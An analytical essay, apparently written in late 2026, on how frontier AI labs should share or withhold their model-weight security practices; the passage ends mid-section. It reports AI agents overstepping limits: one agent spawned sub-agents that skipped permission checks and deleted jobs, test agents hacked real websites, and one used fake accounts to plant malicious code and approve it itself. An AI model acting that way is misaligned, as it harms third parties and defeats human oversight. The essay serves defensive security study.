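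The same contractor platforms had a larger failure that went unnoticed for months. From May 2025 until April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off the biological filters for all traffic on the platforms, about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. It also stopped the platforms from recording what the filters would have caught. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic concedes that a malicious actor could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. A later review of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

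Also in 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code sends a user's requests to a model and carries out the model's instructions on the user's computer. The code contains no weights, so anyone who copies it still needs access to a model.

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intrusion had not exposed weights, source code or conversations. The company accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty scheme, which pays outsiders for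 reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

In a suspected insider case the same month, an OpenAI engineer was arrested on 9 October, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested*. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. If the accusation is true, the engineer may have been seeking plans and conversations, which the controls on the weights do not protect.

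Nobody is known to have reached the weights in any of these incidents, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the labs keep their weights separate from their office systems. But few of the people involved seem to have been looking for weights. Cathedral wanted to demonstrate a weakness, and the contractors wanted to use models they had not been assigned. The incidents therefore do not show how well the inner defences would work against a thief who had planned for them.

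In an accident at Anthropic, an employee whose AI use the company did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the permission checks, and one of those deleted many other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If an agent had quietly copied a file instead, nothing would have been missing to alert staff, although the limits on outbound data might still have stopped it from sending the file out.

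### Attackers with AI agents

AI agents now do some of the work of the specialists RAND counted when it graded attackers, so the same budget can buy a stronger attack than in 2024. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Their team was smaller than the ten professionals in RAND's definition of OC3. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, adds that they were taking part in a bug-hunting programme.

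In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, which had internet access and lacked their usual safeguards. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets on the internet without a person directing each step. In the most serious case, an attempted supply chain attack, the agent picked the wrong target, opened accounts under false identities and proposed a genuine bug fix to a public software project with malicious code hidden inside it. It then used a second account to approve its own change.

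The same trick could defeat a lab's two-person approval. The agent failed, and a public software project is easier to approach than a lab's internal code. Still, the attempt combined several steps that would once have needed a patient human attacker. If a lab stays at SL3 while such agents improve, it will be able to stop a shrinking share of its potential attackers.

### The missing theft

There is still no public case of anyone stealing a closed frontier model's weights from the lab that built it. The nearest cases are the leaks of LLaMA and of an older Mistral model.

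The absence of reported thefts is some evidence that publicity-seeking attackers haven't stolen a frontier model, but very little evidence that states haven't, because the best-resourced state attacks mostly stay secret, as RAND's experts noted. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose somebody initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has stolen a frontier model, and that nine in ten such thefts stay secret. The absence of reports should lower their estimate only to about 18%. If the suspected thief were instead a hacktivist who would post the weights online nine times out of ten, their estimate should fall from 20% to about 2%.

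A lab may not know that its weights have been stolen, since faults and intrusions can go unnoticed for a year or so, as Anthropic's missing filters and the SolarWinds operation did. Even if no state had stolen any weights by December 2026, this might only mean that none had yet tried hard enough. The labs' statements about what they can't stop are better evidence of their exposure than the lack of a known theft.

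### What other labs could have learned

An incident at OpenAI has already led Anthropic to find a serious problem of its own. In an evaluation Anthropic had run, its AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. According to thezvi, Anthropic noticed only after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which prompted a large review of old records. Anthropic only needed to know that models under test could get onto the internet without anyone noticing, and did not need OpenAI's network plans.

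The other incidents hold lessons too, though each would have called for different information.

| Incident | What another lab would have needed to know | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's messaging system, 2023 | How the hacker got in, and what staff had discussed there | Incident report |
| Anthropic's missing filters, 2025 to 2026 | That one setting turned off both the filters and their records | Incident report |
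| Contractors' access to Mythos Preview, 2026 | Which platform had the flaw, and how the contractors used it | Vulnerability until the repair, then incident report |
| Claude Code's source code, 2026 | How the code got out, and which check would have caught it | Incident report |
| Hacktron's entry into OpenAI, September 2026 | Which flaws the researchers used, and what Claude contributed | Vulnerability until the repair, then incident report |
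| Cathedral's entry into Anthropic, October 2026 | Which third-party software let the agents in | Vulnerability until the repair, then incident report |
| The recording device at OpenAI, October 2026 | How somebody found the device, and how long it had been there | Incident report |

The public account of the missing filters is probably enough for other labs. Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps, and a lab that reads about the setting can look for one like it the same day. But other labs learned of the messaging break-in only after a newspaper found out about it. An early warning might have led them to move sensitive discussions to a better protected system.

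The timing of a warning matters most when labs share a supplier. If another lab used the software through which Cathedral got into Anthropic's systems, it would have needed the product's name and a description of the weakness within hours. Those details would also have helped any thief who got them before the supplier fixed the flaw. Waiting for the fix removes most of that danger, but also much of the benefit of a warning.

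A lab could share every lesson in the table without handing over its complete configuration. Another lab would need to know what failed, and sometimes whose product was involved, but not where the weights are stored or how much data is allowed to leave the machines that hold them.

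## The case for publishing security practices

People who favour publication want labs to describe publicly, at least in general terms, how they protect their weights, as well as sharing lessons from particular incidents. Anyone could then copy the good ideas and point out the bad ones. Their case starts from a rule that cryptographers have followed for more than a century.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

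In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if the enemy captured it. Armies had begun to send orders by telegraph, and a codebook (a confidential dictionary for encoding messages) was easy to lose on a battlefield. A captured codebook exposed every message written with it, and the army had to print and distribute a new one. A cipher can instead rely on a key, a short secret such as a word or number that determines how the cipher scrambles a message. If the enemy learns the key, the army only has to choose another.

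Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography is that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it as "the enemy knows the system". Similarly, a former official of the US National Security Agency told the computer scientist Steven Bellovin that colleagues there assumed the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin. Most civilian encryption today relies on published algorithms and secret keys.

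Some of a lab's defences also work against a thief who knows about them. A cable that can carry only 100 gigabytes a year has that limit whether or not the thief knows the figure. A thief who knows that two people must approve every copy of the weights still has to recruit or impersonate two people. A decoy copy of the weights is an exception because it works only if the thief can't tell that it is fake. But a lab can move a decoy in an afternoon, so it can reasonably keep the location secret, as it would a key.

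The comparison doesn't hold for anything a lab can't change quickly. A data centre takes years to build. A lab can't replace the 20 people who are allowed to copy the weights just because their names have leaked, and it may depend on a supplier that has no substitute. Habits are also hard to change, such as a reviewer approving requests without reading them.

Advocates of openness infer that a lab should never rely on keeping hard-to-change facts about its security secret, because some will leak and the lab will then be stuck with them. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues more generally that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system that depends on many secrets is brittle. This is sound design advice, but it does not follow that a lab should publish these facts. If they are hard to change, disclosing them is also hard to undo. Kerckhoffs wanted a cipher that would stay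 secure if the enemy captured it, which is different from wanting the army to disclose it. Governments still often keep their own ciphers secret, perhaps as an extra layer of protection for designs that would be strong anyway.

The principle therefore shows at most that publishing a sound design does little harm. Advocates also have to show that it does some good.

### Finding mistakes

Outsiders may notice errors that a system's designers missed. Steven Bellovin and Randy Bush argued in 2002 that hiding a vulnerability makes it less likely to be repaired and more likely to be exploited. They pointed to cryptography, where open analysis has repeatedly exposed weaknesses and led to better algorithms.

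The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* was published in the hope of the same benefit. Version 0.1 lists unresolved questions and says that new evidence may change the requirements. For example, it calls for labs to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on AI systems, but acknowledges that the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. About 100 people, including security engineers from frontier labs, had already worked on the technical side, and publication gives the drafters a chance to hear from others they did not know to invite.

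However, a cipher is unusually easy to check because anyone can run it on their own computer. Someone who reads a lab's security plan can notice that a control is missing, but can't tell whether the lab has applied the controls it lists. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic described filters against biological misuse in some detail, but readers could not have learned from this that a setting had turned the filters off on its contractors' platforms.

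Labs can also get outside scrutiny without publishing anything. Auditors who reviewed the first design of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls suggested important improvements, and the company pays outsiders to attack its real systems. AI may reduce the need for human outsiders. In October 2026 Anthropic reported on an automated system that searches for jailbreaks, or ways to get a model past its safeguards. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and it took one or two days, while the human contest had taken weeks or months. This test concerned filters for biological weapons, and finding a flaw in how a whole company guards its weights is a much less well-defined problem. Still, the need for outside scrutiny is a weaker reason to publish for a lab with private auditors and strong models of its own than for a lab with neither.

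### Smaller labs and suppliers

The leading developers can exchange confidential information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that they fund. A small lab outside the forum, a university, or a company that runs somebody else's model may hold weights that are nearly as dangerous, but these organisations depend on what others publish. METR (2025) has written an example of a complete safety and security framework for a hypothetical developer and placed it in the public domain for anyone to reuse. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* advises organisations of every kind, for instance to plan for about ten times as many reports of software flaws over the next two years or so.

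A lab's suppliers need guidance too. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have security controls equivalent to its own, including code review by several people and protection against insiders. It can send those partners its requirements under a confidentiality agreement, but it has no contract with its suppliers' suppliers, and a public document is the easiest way to reach them.

Anthropic has already had to open up one closed arrangement, Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to its Mythos model to look for security flaws. The partners themselves had asked for confidentiality. In May 2026, Anthropic began allowing them to share findings, best practices, tools and code with outside security teams, regulators, the press and volunteer maintainers of open-source software, as reported in Techzine's *Anthropic allows partners to share findings from Mythos*. The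 change lets partners warn others who may be exposed to the same flaws, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. They must still follow responsible disclosure norms, which generally means giving the maker time to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. The case concerns flaws more than ways of guarding weights, but it shows how quickly a closed group can find that outsiders need its information.

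Expert contributors to *AI Security Priorities* rated an open hub of tools and guidance as the most cost-effective project, but publication can't solve everything for a small lab. The paper notes that organisations often fail to adopt fixes that already exist. They may not have heard of a fix, may lack the money or staff for it, or may be unable to fit it into their systems. A free document helps mainly with the first of these problems.

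### Promises that outsiders can check

Governments and the public have to decide whether a lab's security is good enough for the models it builds, and to do that they need to be able to read what the lab has promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' safety policies, including their information security measures. METR could make this comparison, and others can check it, because the companies published their policies.

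Publishing a security policy also lets outsiders see when a company changes a promise, which it could otherwise do without their knowledge. In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, pointed out that the policy now included security at RAND's SL4 only as a recommendation for the whole industry. Earlier versions had presented it, under another name, as something Anthropic itself would do, with an exception if competitors did less. Anthropic kept its existing protections.

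The policy also requires Anthropic to keep a public Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals with target dates. One goal was to try out extreme security on a small scale, including isolated networks. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of old versions, records the progress on this goal. In May 2026 the company moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted to put the resources into broader improvements. It also said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. In October it reported that it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but had not focused on the matching physical controls. Because these updates are published, readers can see the delay, the doubts and the unfinished work, and ask about them.

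Anthropic says in the roadmap that it publishes its goals to put pressure on its own departments to work together, and in the hope that other developers will publish goals "that we can learn from in turn". It believes openness has worked this way before, and credits its first scaling policy, from 2023, with encouraging other companies to adopt somewhat similar standards within a few months. But governments were also pressing for such policies, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to publish them, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic's example mattered. Williams and Freund worry that its example will also lower standards, because companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's will use its looser version as an excuse to weaken their own.

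Critics also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. Outsiders can see from a published commitment what a lab has promised, but someone with access to internal information has to check whether the lab has kept that promise. Independent reviewers can do this without the public having the same access. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to give such reviewers an almost unredacted risk report if the report covers models past its threshold for automated research and the public version is heavily redacted. The reviewers then publish their view of the report and of whether the redactions are reasonable. If this works, the public can judge a lab's security without reading the sensitive details, so the argument from accountability supports publishing commitments and reviewers' conclusions more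 than it supports publishing security configurations.

### Chips and buildings

Labs depend on chip makers and data centre companies for some of the strongest defences, and have to approach them years in advance. An open specification shows these suppliers what several customers are likely to want, whereas a private request from one lab is weak evidence of a market. The *SL5 Standard* presents its requirements as additions to a US government catalogue of security controls, so companies that already follow the catalogue can quickly see what is new. Chip makers and data centre operators helped shape the draft, and those that did not take part can still build to it.

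Suppliers may build features that nobody has specified in public. A lab that buys enough chips can negotiate privately, and some labs already work on confidential computing with their cloud providers. The argument for publishing specifications is most convincing for features that no single lab would pay for alone.

### What labs have been willing to print

The labs' own publications suggest what they think a thief can safely read. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended practices the company was still putting in place, hoping to advance public discussion of how all labs could secure their models. Two years later, its ASL-3 report described two-person control of the weights step by step. An employee logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason, a second person approves the request in real time, and the permission expires after a limited time. Anthropic also disclosed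 that 5.2% of its staff worked on security or closely related tasks. It had added more than 100 controls but described only a selection, most of them briefly, and omitted how fast data can leave the protected systems. It said it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls but did not list them, and that list would probably be more useful to a thief than the rest of the report.

The Frontier Model Forum's July 2024 *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices is more general. It draws on publications by the Forum's members and discussions with their security experts, and recommends well-known principles: giving people only the access they need, requiring at least two administrators for critical tasks, and encrypting weights in storage and in transit. It also recommends running bug bounties and following existing security standards. It does not describe any member's actual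 set-up, or mention egress limits or protecting weights while a model is running. It warns that its advice might not suit every firm.

This brief was meant to be the first in a series with more detail on practices specific to frontier models. By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs, and only one other, a June 2026 brief on AI agents, had security practices in its title. When several labs have to agree on a public text, they seem to settle on things that few security professionals would dispute.

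Anthropic's roadmap is more revealing because it describes one company's plans. Anthropic says it redacted parts of the public version to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. The redactions may keep these details from outsiders, but all full-time employees can read the unredacted version, so one disloyal employee could leak them.

### The attacker reads the same document

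One objection to publishing is that a thief can read whatever a small lab or a regulator can. Advocates reply that a control specification doesn't reveal how a particular lab applies it, or whether the lab follows it at all. The US intelligence agencies accept this reasoning for their own secure rooms. Although few organisations care more about secrecy, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes the construction rules for these rooms, and the *SL5 Standard* takes much of its physical design from them.

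The reply is convincing for general principles and for most control specifications, but less so for documents that show what a lab has not yet done. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic listed a trial in which everyone, including its researchers, would use models through an interface without touching the raw weights. By April it had chosen two other projects. This gives a spy a reason to find out whether its researchers still handle raw weights, though it doesn't prove that they do. A dated goal can also suggest how long a weakness will last, which would interest a state that plans its operations years ahead.

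Specifications can also reveal weaknesses. The *SL5 Standard* describes gaps in current chips that no lab can close by itself, so an attacker can assume that every lab using those chips has them. Leaving the gaps out would have given chip makers less reason to fix them. Whether publishing such a gap helps attackers more than defenders depends on whether capable attackers already know about it and how soon somebody can fix it.

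## The case for sharing only within a closed body

Publishing a weakness helps defenders only if they can fix it before attackers exploit it. A closed body, which shares information only with admitted members, is meant to give defenders time to do so. Its supporters agree that labs need to learn from one another, but they would share sensitive details only with people who can use them and have promised to protect them.

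### One lab's warning

Frontier labs face largely the same attackers. According to *AI Security Priorities*, hostile states coordinate their campaigns and share tools and techniques, while defenders often work alone. When one lab discovers an attack, the others may therefore not learn of it until it happens to them.

Suppose some hackers have a technique with a 10% chance of stealing the weights from each of six labs, and they try the labs in turn. If the attempts are independent and the labs share nothing, the chance of at least one theft is about 47%. If the first lab notices the attempt and warns the other five in time for them to block the technique, the chance stays at 10%. The public should care about the chance of any theft, since a stolen model is dangerous whichever lab lost it. These numbers are invented, and they overstate the benefit of sharing because the first lab may notice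 nothing, or the others may need longer to repair their systems than the hackers need to move on.

A security team can do little if it learns only that somebody tried to steal a rival's weights. A detailed warning is more useful, but it can also show a thief where the targeted lab is weak. The lab can include more detail if only a small, known group will read the report.

A closed body also gives labs a reason to contribute, because it can require members to share in return for what they receive. A lab that publishes its lessons helps competitors who may offer nothing back. Sharing within a closed body is also faster, since security staff at a few labs can agree in advance whom to call and do not have to wait for lawyers to approve a public text. *AI Security Priorities* notes that a handful of labs hold much of the most important knowledge and that a vulnerability may stop mattering within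 months as models change.

### How experts ranked information sharing

The ranking in *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, suggests that many specialists want such a system. More than 20 experts took part. The team interviewed senior figures, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible projects. Seven other experts judged how hard each project would be. A project's importance was its average score, and its cost-effectiveness weighed that importance against the effort needed and the work already under way.

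Information and incident sharing ranked second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The open hub of tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. These results are compatible because the hub would hold material that anyone may read, while the sharing system would carry threat intelligence and incident reports. The system the experts scored was also broader than a group limited to labs, since its description covered "AI labs, industry, and government".

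Four of the twelve authors disclosed commercial interests. Three work for Irregular, which tests and audits the security of AI labs, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. The fourth co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The disclosure lists several recommendations that could bring Irregular business, including standards and audits, but information sharing is not among them. RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether these interests had influenced the recommendations. The small number of scorers is a bigger reason for caution, because the order could have changed if a few of the 14 had scored differently.

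### Sorting information by trust

Thurnherr (2025) considered a similar decision for governments in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International...*. AI safety institutes (AISIs) are public bodies that test advanced models, and the British and American ones get sensitive information from the companies they work with. Both also belong to an international network of AISIs whose members have promised to share findings "as appropriate".

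Thurnherr proposes that the institutes share useful information unless it might contain a company's proprietary information or could, if leaked, advance AI capabilities or harm national security. They should keep information that meets either condition from the network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They should decide unclear cases one by one.

| Tier | Examples | Default |
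|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Standards for evaluating models and managing risks, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute | Share with the network |
| "Gray Area" | Early safety research, detailed test methods, forecasts of AI capabilities | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Detailed cyber incident reports from frontier companies, test results before a model's release, model weights | Do not share with the network |

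Thurnherr puts incident reports in the top tier because detailed ones would spread knowledge of the companies' vulnerabilities, which someone could use to steal a model if it leaked. Sharing the reports would also help other institutes prepare for the misuse of a stolen model and give them more reason to trust the British and American institutes. Thurnherr still concludes that the network, as it stood, was not the best forum for such sensitive reports, though less detailed versions might be suitable. An institute that passed on too much could also lose the companies' trust, and companies not legally required to share information could stop doing so.

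The paper supports sharing detailed reports within a group that is smaller than the network and whose members have more reason to trust one another. The network is already a closed body, open only to government institutes, so the paper's case does not extend to every closed group.

The paper has no category for security best practices. The nearest are standards for managing risks and lessons about running an institute, which Thurnherr would share by default, but neither is about guarding weights. Thurnherr's two questions still suggest an answer. A control specification such as "limit the data that can leave the weight enclave" could go to the network because it contains no company's secrets and would help a thief very little, but one lab's exact limit and the model of the device that enforces it could not. The paper therefore supports restricting detailed incident reports, but not restricting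 security practices in general. Thurnherr also says that later work should split the categories more finely. Thurnherr reasons about what a leak could do, but gives no data on how often such networks leak.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Some labs already have a closed body, the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from frontier AI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six companies in the information-sharing pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI is not among them.

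The agreement covers three categories of information. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data). The second is threats, meaning attempts to manipulate frontier models or get unauthorised access to them. A member might describe who the attackers are, how they got in and what technical traces they left. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act on its own in dangerous ways.

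Defining this scope and setting up legal protections took about a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Because the members are rivals, the protections have to cover intellectual property and competition law. Recipients may use what they learn in only nine ways, all of which must serve safety or security. These include improving threat detection, fixing vulnerabilities in their own systems and planning for incidents. For example, a company that learns of a rival model's new hacking ability may use the information to design a safety test, but not to plan a competing product. The Forum says it also built technical safeguards, but the 2026 brief does not describe them.

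The Forum keeps the scope narrow because, it argues, a vague mandate would bury members in low-value reports while important information failed to reach the people who needed it. With defined categories, each company can send the specialists who work on the problem. The Forum also wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from legally required incident reports. In its view, near misses and early warning signs belong in the voluntary channel, and companies will withhold them if mentioning one to the group can trigger a legal duty to report it.

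For weight security, the threat category is the most useful. A lab that caught somebody trying to copy its weights could tell the other members how the intruder got in. The examples of flaws are mostly ways to make a model misbehave, although the wording is broad enough to include a flaw in the software that guards the weights. None of the three categories clearly covers how a lab sets its egress limits, vets its staff or arranges its enclaves. Members may discuss these elsewhere in the Forum, since their security experts contributed to its 2024 brief on security practices. But the agreement, like Thurnherr's tiers, seems designed mainly for sharing information about problems, with no obvious place for describing defences that work.

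### The proposed AI-ISAC

Companies in sectors such as water, finance and health care exchange warnings through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC and gave the task of setting it up to the White House's cyber office, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first such centre for a technology rather than a sector. AI companies would probably use it to share information about threats and to brief the government, which could then alert other businesses.

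The plan's stated aim is to spread information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, so it applies as much to a hospital facing AI-written phishing emails as to a lab guarding weights. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret tampering with AI models, proposes an AI-ISAC that is closer to what the labs need, in which frontier developers and national security agencies would exchange threat intelligence.

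Progress has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described the plan for an AI information-sharing centre as "a pre-decisional memo" and knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials did not want to duplicate private groups, or to design the centre so badly that industry would later set up a rival. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's own centre, had already called for using existing bodies. The new centre appears not to have launched by December 2026.

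The government has meanwhile opened other channels. In January 2025, CISA (2025) issued a playbook for voluntarily reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. In July 2026, the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share software vulnerabilities that advanced models have found, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for these vulnerabilities, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley. A lab could use Gold Eagle to report a flaw that its model found in a bank's software, but the clearinghouse was not set up for comparing ways to guard weights.

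It is also unclear which agency would lead. In August 2026 the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making AI, including model weights, a critical infrastructure sector led by CISA. Johnson (2026) reported in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that this status can bring free help after an incident and real-time threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, predicted a turf war over the lead role.

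According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the government's new Super Intelligence Force assigned Emil Michael, a government official, to set up incident reporting in October. According to *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026), CISA was absent from public discussions of the task force by November. A lab that discovered an attempted theft in late 2026 could have reported it to several parts of the government, but there was no AI-ISAC to pass the warning to other labs.

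### Private discussion with a public result

The SL5 Task Force, which drafted the *SL5 Standard*, keeps its discussions among participants and publishes the results. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that runs the project, describes about 50 participants in two tracks. In the executive track, decision-makers from labs, data centres, chip companies and government look for obstacles to SL5 and ways to remove them. In the technical track, security researchers and engineers, some of them from the labs, work in groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. The task force also plans to build prototypes of new defences and propose joint research with government agencies such as DARPA, the US military's research agency.

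When a closed group drafts a standard and then publishes it, a lab's engineer can explain to the group why a rule would not work in practice without publicly disclosing details of the lab's systems. The published standard need not reveal which lab's problem led to a requirement. Small labs and suppliers outside the group can still read the standard, which addresses one of the main complaints about closed bodies. Labs may still be guarded in front of the chip and data centre companies that sell to their rivals.

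The method suits control specifications, which can take months to write and stay useful for years, but it would be far too slow for a warning about an intruder. To share both, labs would need a task force like this one for practices and a body like the Frontier Model Forum for urgent threats.

### Labels for passing information on

Members of a closed body need to know who they can share information with. Security teams usually handle this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The sender chooses a label, and a recipient who wants to share more widely than the label allows has to ask the sender first. Version 2.0, from 2022, has four colours and a stricter form of amber. The examples below are invented.

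| Label | Who may have the information | Example from a lab |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients, such as the people in a meeting | An unfixed flaw in the device that enforces the egress limit |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The name of a supplier whose software let an intruder in |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | Traces of an intrusion that clients should look for |
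| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not through public channels | A common trick for recruiting lab staff as spies |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | General advice on two-person approval |

The sender of a report can relax its label later. A lab might mark an incident report red on the first day, amber once the other labs need to act, and clear after the supplier has fixed the flaw. A closed body can therefore share a report with more people over time and does not have to keep everything secret for ever.

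Strict labels can hinder repairs. An engineer who receives a red warning may not pass it to the colleagues who would have to change the system. An amber warning can go to an organisation's clients, but the protocol defines clients as those who receive security services from the organisation. A data-labelling contractor might not count, even if the contractor has the flaw, and the lab would then need the sender's permission to warn it. The labels also work only if recipients respect them, which depends partly on whom the body admits and what happens to members that break the rules.

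### Membership, government and expulsion

Each new member may bring useful warnings, but it also adds people who could leak. Suppose each member organisation has a 5% chance per year of leaking something serious, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 26% with six members and about 95% with 60. A large body should therefore assume that its reports will leak.

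A body could require a minimum level of security for membership. This would protect existing members but exclude the weakly defended labs that most need advice. *AI Security Priorities* suggests tiered access as one possible rule. Newcomers might then receive instructions for blocking an attack, while only long-standing members saw the full report on which the instructions were based. It also mentions membership fees and required contributions, so that companies cannot take information without giving any. The Frontier Model Forum plans to include other frontier companies but has not said in its brief how they would qualify.

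The body's records also need protection. A spy who obtained an archive of six labs' incidents and unfixed flaws would not have to break into six companies to learn about them. The organisers could reduce this danger by deleting the details of a flaw once every member has fixed it, although they would then have less material for studying long-term patterns.

It is harder to decide whether to include the government. Intelligence agencies may know about state operations that no lab has noticed, and they can share classified warnings only with people with the right clearances. But a lab may not want to describe its mistakes in front of officials who could penalise it. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the Department of Homeland Security's new council for discussing threats to infrastructure has this problem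 because its charter leaves out liability protections that the previous council offered. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said industry leaders had relied on those protections to talk candidly.

A compromise is to keep officials out of the members' meetings but give them summaries that omit the labs' names and technical details. Government agencies could send warnings back the same way. The Frontier Model Forum started with companies alone and is exploring ways to share with governments. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a new safety body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, but its purpose is to set standards.

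Neither the Forum's 2025 announcement nor its 2026 brief explains who could expel a member that leaked information or used it to compete. If expulsion required every member's consent, the accused company could block it. If a simple majority were enough, four of the Forum's six members could remove a rival for commercial reasons. An independent panel would be fairer, but more people would have to see the sensitive evidence.

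Proving who leaked a report could also be difficult when six companies have it. The body could give each company a slightly different version, so that a leaked copy could be traced to its source. Expulsion would stop a company from receiving new reports, but the company would still know what it had already read.

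## The case for keeping security details inside each lab

A closed information-sharing body can't leak security details that labs never give it. On the strictest view, labs should exchange only general principles, such as letting as few people as possible read the weights. Each lab would keep its configuration, incident reports and unfixed flaws to itself, and would turn to its own government for help against foreign spies. The leading labs do not go this far, since six companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum, but the arguments also apply to how much a member should tell such a body.

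### Secrets that fit into a conversation

Some of the best support for keeping security details inside each lab comes from a RAND study of algorithmic insights rather than model weights. These insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. For the study, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026, RAND consulted 20 experts about how each of its five grades of attacker might steal such insights. It consulted half of the experts at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025.

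The study lists 44 methods of attack, 38 from RAND's 2024 report on model weights and six new ones. Most of the new methods work because people can say an idea aloud or display it. A spy can draw information out of an employee through what seems like small talk, approach a former employee, read a screen over someone's shoulder, watch or listen from outside the building, or hide a recording device inside it. The sixth method is to tamper with training data so that a model later outputs secrets.

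The experts rated human channels as highly feasible for every grade of attacker, from OC1 to OC5. Moving 2 terabytes of weights out of a data centre takes skill and time, but even an amateur can talk to a researcher at a conference dinner. The study's main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the second of the study's five security levels, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. The third level adds formal compartments with code words and lists of authorised people, and the fourth uses encryption to separate them. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

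The study concerns AI research know-how, so applying it to the exchange of security know-how between labs is an inference. The inference is reasonable where a security detail is just as short and easy to repeat. An employee could reveal in one sentence which supplier makes the device that caps outgoing data, or that one manager approves most exceptions, and the cap would not prevent it. If a lab should hide such facts from most of its own staff, it seems odd to share them with five competitors.

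But a stolen training method may stay useful to a thief for years, while a detail about one lab's defences helps mainly against that lab, and only until the lab changes it. The study's concern about researchers also stems from their field's culture of open discussion, which security teams presumably share less. RAND asked attendees of the Frontier Model Forum to comment on its draft, so people around the leading labs can evidently discuss how to guard secrets without disclosing them.

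### Recipients and leavers

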